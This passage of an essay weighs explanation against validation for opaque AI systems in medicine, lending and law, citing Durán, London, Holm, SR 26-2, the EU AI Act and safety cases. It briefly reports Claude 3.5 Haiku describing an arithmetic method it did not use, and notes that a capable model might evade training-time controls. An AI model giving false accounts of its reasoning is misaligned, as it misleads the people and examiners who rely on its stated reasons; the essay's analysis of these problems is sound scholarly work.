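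Devices are easier to test independently than senses, because there is usually something else to check them against. Roxanne could check her gas gauge by filling the tank and reading the pump. The practical danger is a test that only looks independent. Suppose a hospital compares a program's diagnoses with the final diagnoses in its patients' records and finds that they agree 85% of the time. If the doctors had seen the program's answer and copied it in half the cases, those cases would all count as successes, and the program would have agreed with the doctors in only 70% of the cases they worked out for themselves. Finding this out requires knowing how the records were written, but not how the program works.

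### Durán's indicators of reliability

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, proposes a reliabilism for algorithms that takes in much more than test scores. On his *computational reliabilism*, people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system produced it. Like Alston, he takes reliability to be a tendency to be right, and not just a good record. To judge whether a system has this tendency, people look for *reliability indicators*, which he sorts into three types:

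- *Technical performance* includes error rates and validation against independent data, and also how the developers collected the data and chose the design.
- *Scientific practice* covers the use of accepted theories and expert knowledge in building the algorithm.
- *Social construction of reliability* covers what happens when other researchers try to replicate the results, argue about them, and accept or reject them.

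No indicator guarantees reliability, and Durán expects their importance to vary from one algorithm to another.

To show why technical performance is not enough, Durán uses a network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions, and reported a score of 0.954. Durán describes this as being right about 95% of the time, but strictly, the score measures ranking. Given a random photo from each group, the network rates the convicted person as more criminal about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently found some real difference between the groups.

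Durán says the network still gives no justification for believing anyone is a criminal, because it has no connection with what is known about crime. He also says examining its workings would not help, since one can't justify an output by citing the functions that computed it. But examining what the network responds to might have helped a lot. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West pointed out that the men without convictions seemed to be smiling slightly in their photos, while the others were not. An explanation in terms of smiles would be an excellent reason to stop believing the outputs, even though it would not justify them.

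Durán says that the indicators confer reliability on an algorithm, but he declines to say how. One way to tell whether an indicator explains a system's reliability or is only evidence of it is to ask whether the system would get worse without the indicator. Destroying the records of a validation study wouldn't change how the algorithm works, so the study is only evidence.

Other indicators are part of the reason a system is reliable. Durán compares an algorithm to a microscope, which is reliable partly because its makers used optical laws to design it. It would work less well with badly shaped lenses, whatever anyone believed about it. His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. It searched a network of known links between diseases, genes and drugs. Its suggestions would have been useless if those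 links had been random.

Careful data collection helps to explain how a system came to be reliable, but not how it works. Scientific debate can provide evidence of a system's limits and also help to improve it. For example, critics warned that baricitinib might weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and according to Durán, the researchers changed the algorithm in response.

This makes computational reliabilism less independent of explanation than Durán suggests. He presents the indicators as external to the algorithm, in contrast to theories that justify outputs by its inner workings. But someone has to know what is inside BenevolentAI to know that it contains accepted biology. That knowledge falls well short of a normative explanation. Sound facts about genes don't demonstrate that a search through them will find a drug that works, so clinical trials were needed to show that it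 had.

### Aristotle's empiric

The demand for explanation has met the most resistance in medicine. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should not insist on it. He began with Aristotle's distinction between an *empiric*, who has learned from experience what works, and someone with a craft, or *techne*, who also knows why it works.

In Aristotle's example, an empiric knows that chicken is good for people, while a pure theorist knows that light meat is but not which meats are light. The empiric is more likely to make someone healthy. A doctor who has the craft knows both and can recommend chicken *because* it is a light meat.

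London thinks that this ideal suits structural engineering. Engineers know what loads a bridge must bear and how its materials behave, so their explanations of their decisions are good grounds for trusting the bridge. Medicine's knowledge of causes is far less complete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than half a century without a settled account of why it works. Doctors' own judgements are often opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with two other illnesses may be drawing on associations that neither she nor anyone else could set out.

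Medical theories also have a poor record of predicting which treatments will work. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, though researchers had some reason to expect each one to succeed. In one large trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to prevent it. They developed more lung cancer than the comparison group, and more of them died.

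London's most serious example is radical mastectomy. For decades surgeons removed the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and nearby lymph nodes, on the theory that taking out as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible, and surgeons could use it to explain the treatment clearly to every patient. When researchers ran trials, they found that less drastic operations worked as well. Many women had undergone a disfiguring operation because of a false explanation.

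His argument can be set out as four premises:

1. In medicine, careful tests are usually better grounds for trusting a treatment than theories about why it should work.
2. Doctors already rely, quite properly, on drugs and judgements that nobody can explain.
3. The most accurate systems are often opaque, so insisting on ones that people can understand often means accepting less accuracy.
4. Less accuracy harms patients, unless some other benefit makes up for it.

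London concludes that a blanket requirement for explanation is unfounded and potentially harmful. But he does not treat accuracy alone as sufficient, and he wants developers to state which task they have validated a program for, test it on varied data, compare it with current care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it once it is in use.

Aristotle supports this argument less than he may seem to. London quotes his advice in the *Ethics* not to demand the reason in all matters alike, because sometimes it is enough to establish the fact. But Aristotle's example there is first principles, which have no further reason behind them, unlike drugs that work for reasons nobody has found yet. In the *Metaphysics* he grants that people with experience often succeed where theorists fail, but he still calls the people with the craft wiser because they know the cause.

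The history of aspirin supports both sides. In 1971 John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. His finding also explained why aspirin irritates the stomach, since prostaglandins help protect the stomach's lining. Further evidence that aspirin relieves headaches would not have revealed that link. Drug companies used the finding to design painkillers that would not irritate the stomach. One of them, Vioxx, largely succeeded, but it also raised the risk of heart attacks, and its maker withdrew it in 2004. Although the explanation was true and useful, the new drug still needed testing.

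The case of radical mastectomy supports premise 1 for the same reason. It shows the danger of accepting an explanation *instead of* a test, but not that an explanation adds nothing to a test. To answer someone who wants both, London needs the claim in premises 3 and 4 that having the explanation means giving something up.

### The pneumonia model

A well-known case seems to show that doing without explanations has drawbacks too. Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how researchers had trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler program, whose rules people could read, had learned from the same records that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, the hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive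 care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients.

Suppose an asthmatic patient has a 5% chance of dying in intensive care and a 25% chance on an ordinary ward, while another patient has a 10% chance on an ordinary ward. If the hospital treats patients like the first in intensive care and patients like the second on the ward, its records will show death rates of 5% and 10%. A hospital that used these rates to decide whom to send home would start with the asthmatic, who is at greater risk without intensive care.

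Caruana and colleagues thought the case showed the value of models that people can read. The network had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could have seen it there, so they preferred a model in which doctors could find and correct the weight given to asthma.

On London's reading, the model correctly predicted a lower risk for asthmatics, given the care that patients actually received. It predicts who is likely to die under current practice, and the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs intensive care. Changing the weight for asthma wouldn't make it suitable for that decision, because every other patient's result also depends on the treatment they received. London thinks the remedy is to decide what a data set can show, validate the model for that task and use it for nothing else.

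Durán takes a related reading from Theunissen and Browning, in which doctors tend to assume that such a model compares patients who all receive the same basic care. The asthma result then makes the model look unreliable to them, although it is statistically accurate. Durán concludes that good technical and scientific indicators are not enough if a system's users make different assumptions from those built into it.

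London seems right that the error was a mismatch between the standard of correctness the model met and the one the doctors needed. But his remedy depends on someone noticing the mismatch. Further tests on old records would not have revealed it, because almost every asthmatic in them had received intensive care. A trial in which the model decided who went home would have revealed it, but some patients would have died. A doctor discovered it by reading one surprising rule. This is a good argument for looking inside a model where possible, though doing so offers less protection against a misleading pattern that looks plausible.

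### When the patient has to choose

One reply to London starts from what doctors owe their patients besides being right. Holm (2023) contrasts two positions in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. On the *Validation View*, a doctor may use an opaque program's output if the program has passed the tests that drugs and devices must pass. On the *Explanation View*, the doctor also needs an explanation of why the program gave that output.

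Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some decisions, but denies that it is enough where doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. In an example he takes from Bjerring and Busch, a program ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts the removal of both breasts first. She will want to know why this treatment is likely to turn out better than the alternatives. Her doctor can tell her about the side effects and the program's high accuracy, but can't answer that question.

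On this reply, premise 2 is false, or at least irrelevant. Nobody can explain why lithium works, but a doctor who prescribes it can explain why she recommends it. She can say who took part in the trials, how many improved, and which facts about the patient make lithium a sensible choice. With an opaque program, nobody can explain the recommendation itself. So lithium is a weaker precedent for relying on unexplained advice than for relying on an unexplained treatment.

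Another part of the reply is that premise 4 wrongly assumes health is the only benefit to weigh against accuracy. A patient who understands her options can decide for herself, and some people would give up a little accuracy for that.

London could answer that a trial of the program itself would give doctors the same kind of evidence for it that they have for lithium. The doctor could then say, "Women like you who followed its advice lived longer on average." That would be a good reason to take the advice seriously, but it wouldn't help much if the patient cared about something other than living longer. A program needs some standard of what makes one treatment better than another in order to rank them, and Holm points out that the right choice for a particular patient depends partly on her own values. She might reject a treatment that would end an activity she lives for. She needs to know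 the standard behind the ranking, and the developers could tell her doctor that even if they couldn't explain any of the program's calculations.

Existing methods probably can't supply the rest. A common technique produces a *heat map*, which colours the parts of a scan that most affected the output. Holm concedes that the map doesn't show what about the coloured area mattered, and that doctors are likely to assume it was whatever they would have noticed. He expects written explanations to partly solve this problem. But even a perfect account of what affected the output would be mechanistic, so it wouldn't tell the patient why the recommendation was a good one, which is what the patient wanted to know.

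### From accurate programs to healthier patients

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard answer London by his own standard, the health of patients, and deny premise 4. If a program only gives advice, its effect on patients depends on what doctors do with its output. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", and they reply that a blanket preference for accurate but opaque models may also be one.

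Part of their evidence is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. People show it most when they are experts in the subject, have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or find the algorithm opaque. Doctors who use an opaque diagnostic program could easily meet all three conditions.

Suppose an opaque program is right 95% of the time, a program that doctors can understand is right 90% of the time, and doctors by themselves are right 75% of the time. If doctors follow the opaque program in half of all cases and the understandable one in four-fifths, and they are no better at spotting one program's errors than the other's, the results are:

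opaque: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 75% = 85%

understandable: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 75% = 87%

The less accurate program leads to more correct diagnoses. These figures are invented, and slightly different ones would favor the opaque program, so the argument shows only that accuracy alone doesn't determine which program is better. For many systems, Hatherley and colleagues claim only this.

Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which some pathologists wanted a program only to point out suspicious areas on a slide. They would judge the areas themselves, so they cared less about the program's accuracy. Patients may feel differently. In another cited study, members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put explanation ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

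Premise 3 is also in doubt. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She argues that simple models can usually do about as well as neural networks on well-organised data with meaningful categories, such as many medical records. She also argues that researchers find and fix more of a model's faults when they can see what it is doing. If she is right, the choice London describes rarely arises for such data. The case is less settled for images, though Hatherley and colleagues note that some researchers have made image-recognition networks easier to interpret without losing much accuracy.

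However, the point about outcomes shows that people have been testing the wrong system, not that tests are insufficient. A doctor and a program treat the patient together, and a trial can compare doctors who have an opaque program with doctors who have an understandable one. London already asks for trials that measure patients' health. If patients did better when their doctors had the understandable program, he would have to prefer it, and he could do so purely because of its results. Explanation would then be valuable for the same reason as a clear display, because doctors work better with it.

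### Reliability and moral justification

Smart and colleagues accept that a reliable but opaque system can justify a belief. But they argue that a justified belief does not by itself justify what someone does to another person because of it. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a prisoner is to commit another crime. A high score can keep someone in prison for longer.

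They argue that a decision like this must be open to challenge and somebody must be answerable for it. Reliability provides neither. A program may predict very accurately how many of 10,000 prisoners the police will arrest again, but this doesn't explain why a particular prisoner would be among them. The prisoner also can't argue with the program or tell it about circumstances it can't take into account.

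Accuracy matters morally, since a less accurate score would keep more people in prison needlessly. But it can't be all that matters. If a court convicted people by a lottery weighted to match crime statistics, nobody would think a good overall success rate made the convictions fair.

Smart and colleagues mainly propose surrounding the program with people and procedures, a moral "wrapper", rather than explaining the program itself. The wrapper would ensure that someone can hear a challenge, change the decision and take responsibility for it. Much of this is possible with an opaque program. If a prisoner showed that the court had entered another man's conviction under his name, a judge could set the score aside without knowing how the program had calculated it. But a prisoner who wants to argue that the program gave too much weight to a real conviction from twenty years ago needs to know how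 much weight it gave.

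## Why regulators and affected people ask for an explanation

The prisoner who asks how much weight a program gave to an old conviction, the judge who reads the score, and the officials who approved the program have different questions. In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021), the philosopher Carlos Zednik argues that a system is always opaque *to somebody*, and that a good explanation lets that person do what they need to do. He uses Marr's levels to sort their questions. A developer repairing a fault has to know how the system computes its outputs and which parts of it do so. Other people may only need to know what it computes, or why. By "why", Zednik means which features of the world the system's outputs track.

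At Lucie's bank, a government examiner has to judge how well the credit network will perform in untested conditions and after future changes. A loan officer has to know when to stop relying on it, and Lucie has to be able to contest the bank's decision to refuse her.

### The examiner and the next recession

Suppose the bank has used the network only in good years, and 98% of the borrowers it approved have kept up their payments. The examiner wants to know what would happen if unemployment doubled. She can't learn this from the 98% figure, because it describes only how borrowers repaid in good years.

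A mechanistic explanation would help her more. If the bank found that the network gives high scores to people who use their cards regularly, she could ask what happens to card use in a recession. But she still wouldn't know why card use should be related to repaying a loan. A normative explanation has to give that reason. The reason might be that regular spending is a sign of a steady job, and people with steady jobs mostly repay. The examiner could then see why the scores might be less reliable in a recession, since last year's spending is no longer a sign of a job this year when firms suddenly lay people off.

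An explanation also narrows what to check after a change. Suppose the maker of the 16-bit calculator gives it a 32-bit register and adder. The largest product it can show rises from 65,535 to about 4.3 billion, and the rest of the proof stays the same. An inspector who has the proof would have to check the new parts but not the multiplication procedure. An inspector with only a test record would have to test the whole calculator again.

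The examiner still needs a success rate. The bank has to hold enough money to cover its losses, and the examiner can't tell from the explanation about steady jobs whether 2% or 10% of borrowers will default.

### When to stop relying on an output

The loan officer could use a rule based purely on results, such as to stop using the network if more than 3% of its borrowers miss payments. But people who lose their jobs may take months to miss a payment, and the bank goes on lending in the meantime. If the officer knows that the scores depend on card use, she can ignore the score of an applicant who pays for everything in cash, without waiting for missed payments. She doesn't need the whole explanation to do this. A list of cases in which to ignore the score would be enough, as long as whoever wrote it understood the network.

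People often misjudge when to rely on a system if they have only its output and an accuracy figure. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment by Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot's help. Those who saw only the chatbot's answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it just as much after it began making more mistakes.

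People can also rely on a system too little. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews, then showed them the answers of a program that was right 86% of the time and let them reconsider. Their final answers were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a group without the program. When they disagreed with the program, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

A more accurate program can lead people to make worse judgments. Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

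The evidence that explanations solve this problem is mixed. In several experiments, showing people which features had most influenced an output hardly improved their decisions. Buijsman points out that these people were also no better at predicting what the system would do next. He concludes that the explanations had failed to produce understanding, so the experiments are weak evidence of what understanding would achieve. His conclusion is plausible, but it makes his view hard to refute, since one can blame any disappointing result on a bad explanation.

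His better evidence comes from a few studies in which explanations tailored to the task made the system's answers easier to check. People relied less on wrong answers and did better overall. This suggests that operators benefit more from reasons they can check than from a description of what went on inside the system.

### Contesting a decision

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing information that someone can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They separate it from two other purposes of explanation. *Justification* is about whether to use a model at all, and experts are responsible for showing that the model is reliable and fair. *Recourse* tells a rejected applicant what to change in order to succeed next time. Someone who contests a decision wants to undo it, and the organisation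 that made it may prefer that nobody finds its mistake.

A success rate doesn't help here, because Lucie can accept that the network is right about 95% of applicants and still argue that it was wrong about her. What she needs to make that argument depends on what went wrong.

A person affected by a decision sometimes needs no explanation of the model. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her debts look too high for her income. If the bank's records are out of date, she only needs to see those records. The bank could prevent the problem by asking all applicants to confirm their figures.

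In another of their examples, a hospital's program predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The prediction has a sensible basis, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia, which makes people tired. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so he can identify the step where the reasoning fails for him. A normative explanation is especially useful to an affected person in a case like this because it sets out the assumptions that connect the input with the right answer, which the person can check against what they know of their own circumstances.

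Yaojun's objection might still fail, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness. Huang and Grote ask only that the information be enough to trigger a review, not to overturn the decision.

Their main subject is *counterfactual explanations*, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". These are more like the gas law than a mechanistic explanation, because they show what an output depends on without describing anything inside the model, so they take little work to produce.

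Huang and Grote discuss the case of Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after he took personality tests. To complain of discrimination, he had to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. That alone didn't establish whether the test was fair to use, so he also had to show that his bipolar disorder had lowered his result and was irrelevant to the job. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point.

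There are also too many counterfactuals to choose from. An employer could tell Behm that he would have got the job with a PhD, which might be true but gives him no grounds for complaint. Huang and Grote borrow the term *explanation hacking* for picking the explanations that suit the organisation. Supplying all the relevant ones takes a lot of work, because discrimination may show up only when several features are changed together. A woman who isn't white might still have been rejected if she were white, or if she were a man, but offered an interview if she were both. Three yes-or-no features that an employer isn't allowed to consider give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

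The proposed remedy is to let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The number is limited because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or work out private information from it.

### Explanations owed whatever the outcome

Buijsman distinguishes arguments about outcomes, such as those from the experiments on reliance, from *procedural* arguments, on which people are owed an explanation even if it would not change any decision. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, which includes the ability to plan one's life around the rules and to hold people accountable for breaking them.

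Seth Lazar argues, as Buijsman reports, that AI systems create power over people and intensify the power that others already have. In a democracy, those who exercise power must follow legitimate procedures and have proper authority. People therefore need explanations to act as a check on the system, even if it serves the common good.

None of the three kinds of answer fully meets Lazar's demand, because he is partly concerned with who had the right to set the standard of correctness. A normative explanation at least makes the standard explicit, so people can object to it. But it could show that a network applies a lending rule perfectly without showing that the bank was entitled to adopt the rule.

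Publishing a system's goals, specification and performance would meet some of this demand without explaining how the system works internally. Buijsman, who has proposed such a scheme, accepts that it helps people oppose a system as a whole more than challenge a single decision.

### What American bank examiners ask for

Since at least 2011, American bank regulators have expected banks to justify a model's design as well as check its results. That April, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. The guidance divided *validation*, the checks on whether a model works as intended, into three parts: evaluating the model's conceptual soundness, monitoring it while it is in use, and analyzing its outcomes. The agencies expected banks to document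 the theory and logic behind a model and to check that its design was consistent with published research and sound industry practice.

In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis as separate parts of validation. Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened, so it produces an empirical generalisation. Conceptual soundness covers the model's design, including its assumptions, its data and the tests its developers ran.

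Conceptual soundness is looser than a normative explanation. A bank can give sensible reasons for each design choice without showing that the outputs meet any standard. But the purpose is similar, since the bank has to give a reason, beyond past good results, to expect good results in the future.

According to SR 26-2, for some models other assessments "may be more practical" than evaluating the theory. Its two examples, interpretability measures and benchmarking to other models, are very different substitutes. An interpretability measure might show that Lucie's network depends on card use, which is part of a mechanistic explanation. Benchmarking might show only that two models give similar answers, and two networks that learned from the same prejudiced assessors would agree closely while making the same errors.

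SR 11-7 put benchmarking under ongoing monitoring, which seems a better place for it. A bank that now uses benchmarking as its main evidence of conceptual soundness will have compared the model's outputs with outcomes and with other outputs, but will still have no account of why the model should work. The new guidance doesn't recommend this, and it still calls for critical analysis of the evidence from development, but its wording doesn't rule it out.

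The new guidance is also milder. SR 11-7 mostly told banks what they "should" do, whereas SR 26-2 describes "sound practice" and sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for not complying, though the agencies can still act against illegal or unsafe practices that result from managing models badly. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

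The guidance doesn't apply to simple arithmetic, so a bank can use the shopkeeper's calculator without validating its concepts. It covers Lucie's network but excludes generative AI, which produces things such as text and images, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Novelty and rapid change are also reasons for an examiner to want an explanation, because a test record is least useful when the system or its uses keep changing.

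### Rules for generative and agentic systems

The bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), promised a joint request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In June, examiners were asking banks directly about human oversight and "kill switches", according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) described questions about whether banks could track and audit AI agents' decisions and how they could shut the agents down. Most of these questions concern the operator's need to know when and how to stop an AI system.

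*Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), whose title is the federal government's new name for AI, announced a framework for the OCC's examiners. The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a system could do rather than to its sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents.

The framework's illustrative method for scoring risks includes explainability as a factor. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains that the test is whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale sufficient to meet duties such as adverse action notices, in which an American lender must give the main reasons for refusing credit.

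A bank could pass this test with a mechanistic explanation. "You were refused because you rarely use your cards" may correctly state what lowered Lucie's score, whether or not rare card use is a good reason to refuse her. With a generative system, the stated reason may not even be true. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, but it had used a different method. A model that drafts credit decisions could likewise give a reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

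According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the OCC framework, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a reviewer may need the expertise, information and authority to reject or halt an action, and oversight may suffer if one person has to approve many actions. Another law firm's summary, Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), reports that validating a system once may not be enough if updates, prompts or outside suppliers can change its behaviour. Like SR 26-2, the framework creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

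### What European law requires

European law gives more to people affected by a decision. Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern *high-risk* systems, which include programs for assessing people's creditworthiness.

Under Article 15, these systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout their use. Their makers must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions. Article 13 requires that the organisation using a system can interpret its outputs and use them properly, so the instructions must also describe the system's purpose and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. Under Article 86, someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

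An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, including Articles 13 and 15, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. How the delay affects Article 86 is less clear. It is in a different chapter of the Act, which had a general starting date of 2 August 2026, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, so it may be of little use before the postponed rules apply.

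The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people in the EU a related right to ask for meaningful information about "the logic involved" in fully automated decisions they are subject to. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found she could not afford it.

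The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Lucie's bank gave her roughly that kind of information when it showed her a diagram of the network and let her watch the calculation run. If a company claims that its method is a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data-protection authority, which then weighs the customer's interests against the company's.

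| | Performance figures | The logic of a decision | Why the decision is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Article 13** | Yes | In part, for the organisation using the system | No |
| **AI Act, Article 15** | Yes | No | No |
| **AI Act, Article 86** | No | Yes, in outline, for the person affected | Not explicitly |
| **GDPR, as read in C-203/22** | No | Yes, for the person affected | No |

The right-hand column is nearly empty, but the court linked its ruling to the GDPR right to contest fully automated decisions, which is the main use people would have for the missing justification. The court said that people need the explanation to contest a decision effectively. It suggested that a company might meet its duty by telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and its usefulness depends on which change in the data the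 company chooses to describe. A customer who learns that a higher income would have got her the contract still doesn't know whether her postcode counted against her.

### Arguing that a system is safe

In some industries, the company that runs a dangerous system must produce the justification itself. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British law has required one for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator may not run a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

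Suppose the operator claims that the crew could escape a fire. It might argue that the fire walls will hold for an hour and that everyone can reach the lifeboats within twenty minutes, citing furnace tests of the walls and timed drills as evidence. The tests and drills yield success rates, and the argument explains why those rates should mean the crew can escape. It also shows what would invalidate the claim, such as smoke filling the corridor to the lifeboats.

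This way of setting out an argument helps people notice when a change matters. Piper Alpha began as an oil platform and had walls that could withstand an oil fire. Its owners later added equipment for processing gas. The disaster began with a gas explosion, which the walls had not been built to resist. An argument that explicitly assumed the only likely fire was an oil fire would have given the owners a reason to reassess the walls.

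A safety case is seldom a full normative explanation, because its steps are mostly judgements rather than proofs. It can cover a system that nobody fully understands, as long as the argument doesn't depend on understanding it. A bank might argue that an opaque agent can't cause a large loss because a separate program blocks any payment above £500 and stops the agent after ten payments in a day. If the blocking program works, the loss can't exceed £5,000 a day, however the agent chooses its payments.

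The same approach is harder to apply to training a more capable AI model. Before training, the model doesn't exist, so it has no test record. The developer would have to argue from earlier models and from the controls around the training run. Results from an earlier model are relevant only if the developer has some reason to expect the new one to behave similarly, and greater capability makes that less certain. The controls would also have to work on a model that might be better at evading them than any the developer has tested.

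### Validation in place of explanation

Many writers think these demands for explanation are a mistake and that regulators should insist on better validation. London makes this argument about medicine, and the philosopher Maya Krishnan makes a more general one. She considers several reasons for wanting to understand a model and argues that there is a better way to address each one. For instance, we can find out whether a program discriminates by comparing its results for different groups, without looking inside it.

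Comparisons of this kind reveal a lot, but Huang and Grote show that they can miss how group membership affects an individual's result. A program might interview 40% of applicants from each of two groups and still reject someone who would have got an interview if they had belonged to the other group. The program couldn't answer that person's complaint by pointing to the equal rates.

Critics also object to requiring better explanations from programs than from people. Companies rarely explain in detail why they turned down a job applicant, and people often can't give the real reasons for their decisions. Part of the answer is that we can question a person and judge the reasons they give. But the objection has some force against rules that would hold a program to a standard that no human manager meets.

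Grote and Paulo propose that independent institutions should establish whether models are safe, much as they do for medicines. This would help the examiner and the loan officer, who could use the institution's list of approved conditions. It could also help Lucie if she had the right to a fresh decision by a person who had never seen the score. She would not have to find the network's mistake, because the new decision would replace the old one. This is probably the critics' best reply to the argument from contestability, though the bank's staff would have to do much of the work that the network was meant to save them.

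Buijsman favours a similar arrangement. At a health insurance company that Zerilli and colleagues described in 2019, a program pays out claims that score highly enough, and employees assess the rest without its help. Every customer whose claim fails can therefore ask a person for the reasons, and nobody has to explain the program.

This works well for insurance claims, since a customer who has been paid has nothing to contest, but less well when people compare themselves with one another. If the bank used the same arrangement for loans, Lucie might get a clear explanation from the officer who refused her and then learn that the network had approved a neighbour with a worse record, for reasons the officer couldn't explain.

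The critics have a stronger case when they warn that an explanation can lead people to trust a system without good reason. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, people were more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation when it came with an explanation, whether or not the recommendation was right.

Experts can make the same mistake. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which was supposed to provide a reason for confidence that did not depend on its flight record. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious design flaws, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some thirty years. They then presented this assumption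 as the conclusion of an argument.

An examiner can guard against this by testing the explanation as well as the system. If Lucie's bank says that its network relies on card use, the examiner can choose a hundred old applications, halve the card payments in each, and ask the bank to predict the new scores before anyone runs the network. If the bank's explanation is merely plausible, many of its predictions will probably be wrong. Good predictions would support the bank's account of how the network scores people, but the examiner would still have to check repayment records to find out whether regular card users repay more often.
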